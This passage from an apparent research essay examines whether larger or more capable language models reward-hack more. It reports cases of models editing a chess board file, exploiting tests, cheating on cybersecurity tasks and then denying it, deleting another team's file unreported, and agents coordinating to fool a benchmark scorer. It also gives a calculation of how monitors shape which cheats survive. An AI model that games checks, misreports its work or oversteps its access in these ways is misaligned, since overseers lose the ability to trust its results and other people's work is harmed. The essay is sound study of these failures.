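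Later work on language models shows no single trend with size. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, two language models, one five times as large as the other, showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao rewrote a set of classic reinforcement learning safety tasks as text, and models with up to 14 billion parameters still learned to hack the rewards. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration caused by the models' initial competence. A larger model would not necessarily explore more than a small one.

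*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training on examples of minor cheating raised successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%, and that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But the training data taught the models to cheat, so the experiment measures how well each model generalized from those examples, not how readily it would have discovered an exploit on its own.

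*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a starker example, in which Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs, while o3 hacked it in 88%. o3 never won a game fairly, and in one case it edited the file that stored the board.

*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* tested GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in tic-tac-toe and chess, and found that they cheated less when they had a workable alternative. Greater ability can therefore reduce cheating on a task that has become easy, even though it can increase cheating on a task that remains impossible without it.

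The evidence from image classifiers is also mixed. Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks, but in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, whether large networks did better or worse than a small one depended on which photographs they were trained on. Results from pretrained classifiers are harder to interpret because larger classifiers were often also trained on more varied images. If a larger one relies less on spurious features, the cause could be its size, its data or its biases.

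### Learners with different biases

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates ability from inclination more clearly. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on programs that exploit their tests, then evaluated them on 13 new types of exploit. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the tests in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

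The larger model used the exploits less, even though the models were about equally able to find them, so ability cannot account for the difference. EleutherAI suggests a link with an earlier observation that Qwen was also slow to learn hacking by reinforcement learning. This could fit a pressure account if Qwen caught up with more training. If it levelled off at a lower rate of hacking with the same reward, its biases would be affecting how much it ends up hacking as well as how quickly it learns to.

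The short-answer experiment leaves the same question open for evolution strategies, which might have reached the nonsense in longer runs.

### Low rates in the newest agents

The best current comparison of deployed agents is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the model cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

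The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models, Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen come from Gray Swan's main page. The other figures in this table come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
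| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, so more capable models do not always cheat more.

The exact figures deserve caution because the scenarios come from only 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Small changes in wording could also affect the results, since *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that such behaviour was highly sensitive to the prompt.

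The tracker's definition of cheating is also broad enough to include behaviour that may not raise an agent's score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. Deleting an unused file of the same size would have freed just as much space. Even a perfect measurement of this behaviour would therefore not show how agents respond to pressure toward a higher score.

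Other tests are less reassuring. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites findings from several sources that individual exploits are taking more steps, and more complicated ones. According to Faisal, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive its automatic scorer. An agent that behaves well on ordinary office tasks can still cheat in elaborate ways on a hard, scored task.

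### Why low rates do not refute the pressure accounts

The models in the tracker did not all train on one fixed score, because developers changed what the models were optimizing as the optimizers became stronger. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully so that models do not settle on unintended solutions with high rewards. Developers also look for reward hacking during training and try to reduce it before release. In September 2026, the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reported that Anthropic had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models.

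A simple calculation shows how the two changes interact. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability a and then earns 1. Cheating also earns 1 unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability p, and a caught cheat costs the model c. Cheating then pays more on average when

1 − p(1 + c) > a.

If c is 1 and honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only if the monitor catches fewer than 20% of cheats. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 5%. Better monitoring and greater ability at the task can therefore each reduce cheating, even when training optimizes reward just as strongly. But greater ability could also help a model avoid the monitor, which would lower p and encourage cheating.

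So a fall in cheating from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions of Claude is compatible with the pressure accounts. But these accounts also predict that training against a monitor will favour whatever cheats the monitor misses, just as Ofria's test favoured organisms that were slow only while being tested. Inspection by other methods should find that these missed cheats make up a growing share of all cheating as training goes on.

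### What would refute them

If this defence explains every low rate by assuming that someone repaired the score, and counts every high rate as confirmation, then no result could count against the theory. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make a similar point about Goodhart's law in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They argue that a failure belongs in one of the law's categories only if there is evidence of the corresponding mechanism, not just of symptoms.

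The broadest prediction, that every stronger optimizer exploits a faulty score more, is false. For four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards, true reward did not fall as agents grew more capable, and the larger *Riverraid* agents improved on both the faulty and the true reward. These results don't rule out a narrower prediction, that more search makes an exploit more common if the exploit scores higher than the best available honest solution and the search can reach it.

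Researchers could test this narrower version with an exploit whose score they have measured. They could train a model until it uses the exploit in 1% of its answers, then keep the reward unchanged and train copies for different lengths of time. Before the experiment, they would have to estimate how long the exploit should take to appear in most answers, since this depends heavily on the training algorithm. If the exploit kept scoring higher than the model's other answers but still appeared in only 1% of them long after the predicted time, the narrower version would have failed too.

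A second experiment would test what explains the low rates. A developer could take an older and a newer base model and train each on both an old set of tasks with known loopholes and the repaired set. If the repairs explain the progress, the newer model should still learn to cheat on the old tasks when honest work earns less reward there. If it stays honest despite thorough training and repeated successful cheats, something about the learner is responsible, and an account based on bias would have to replace the pressure accounts.
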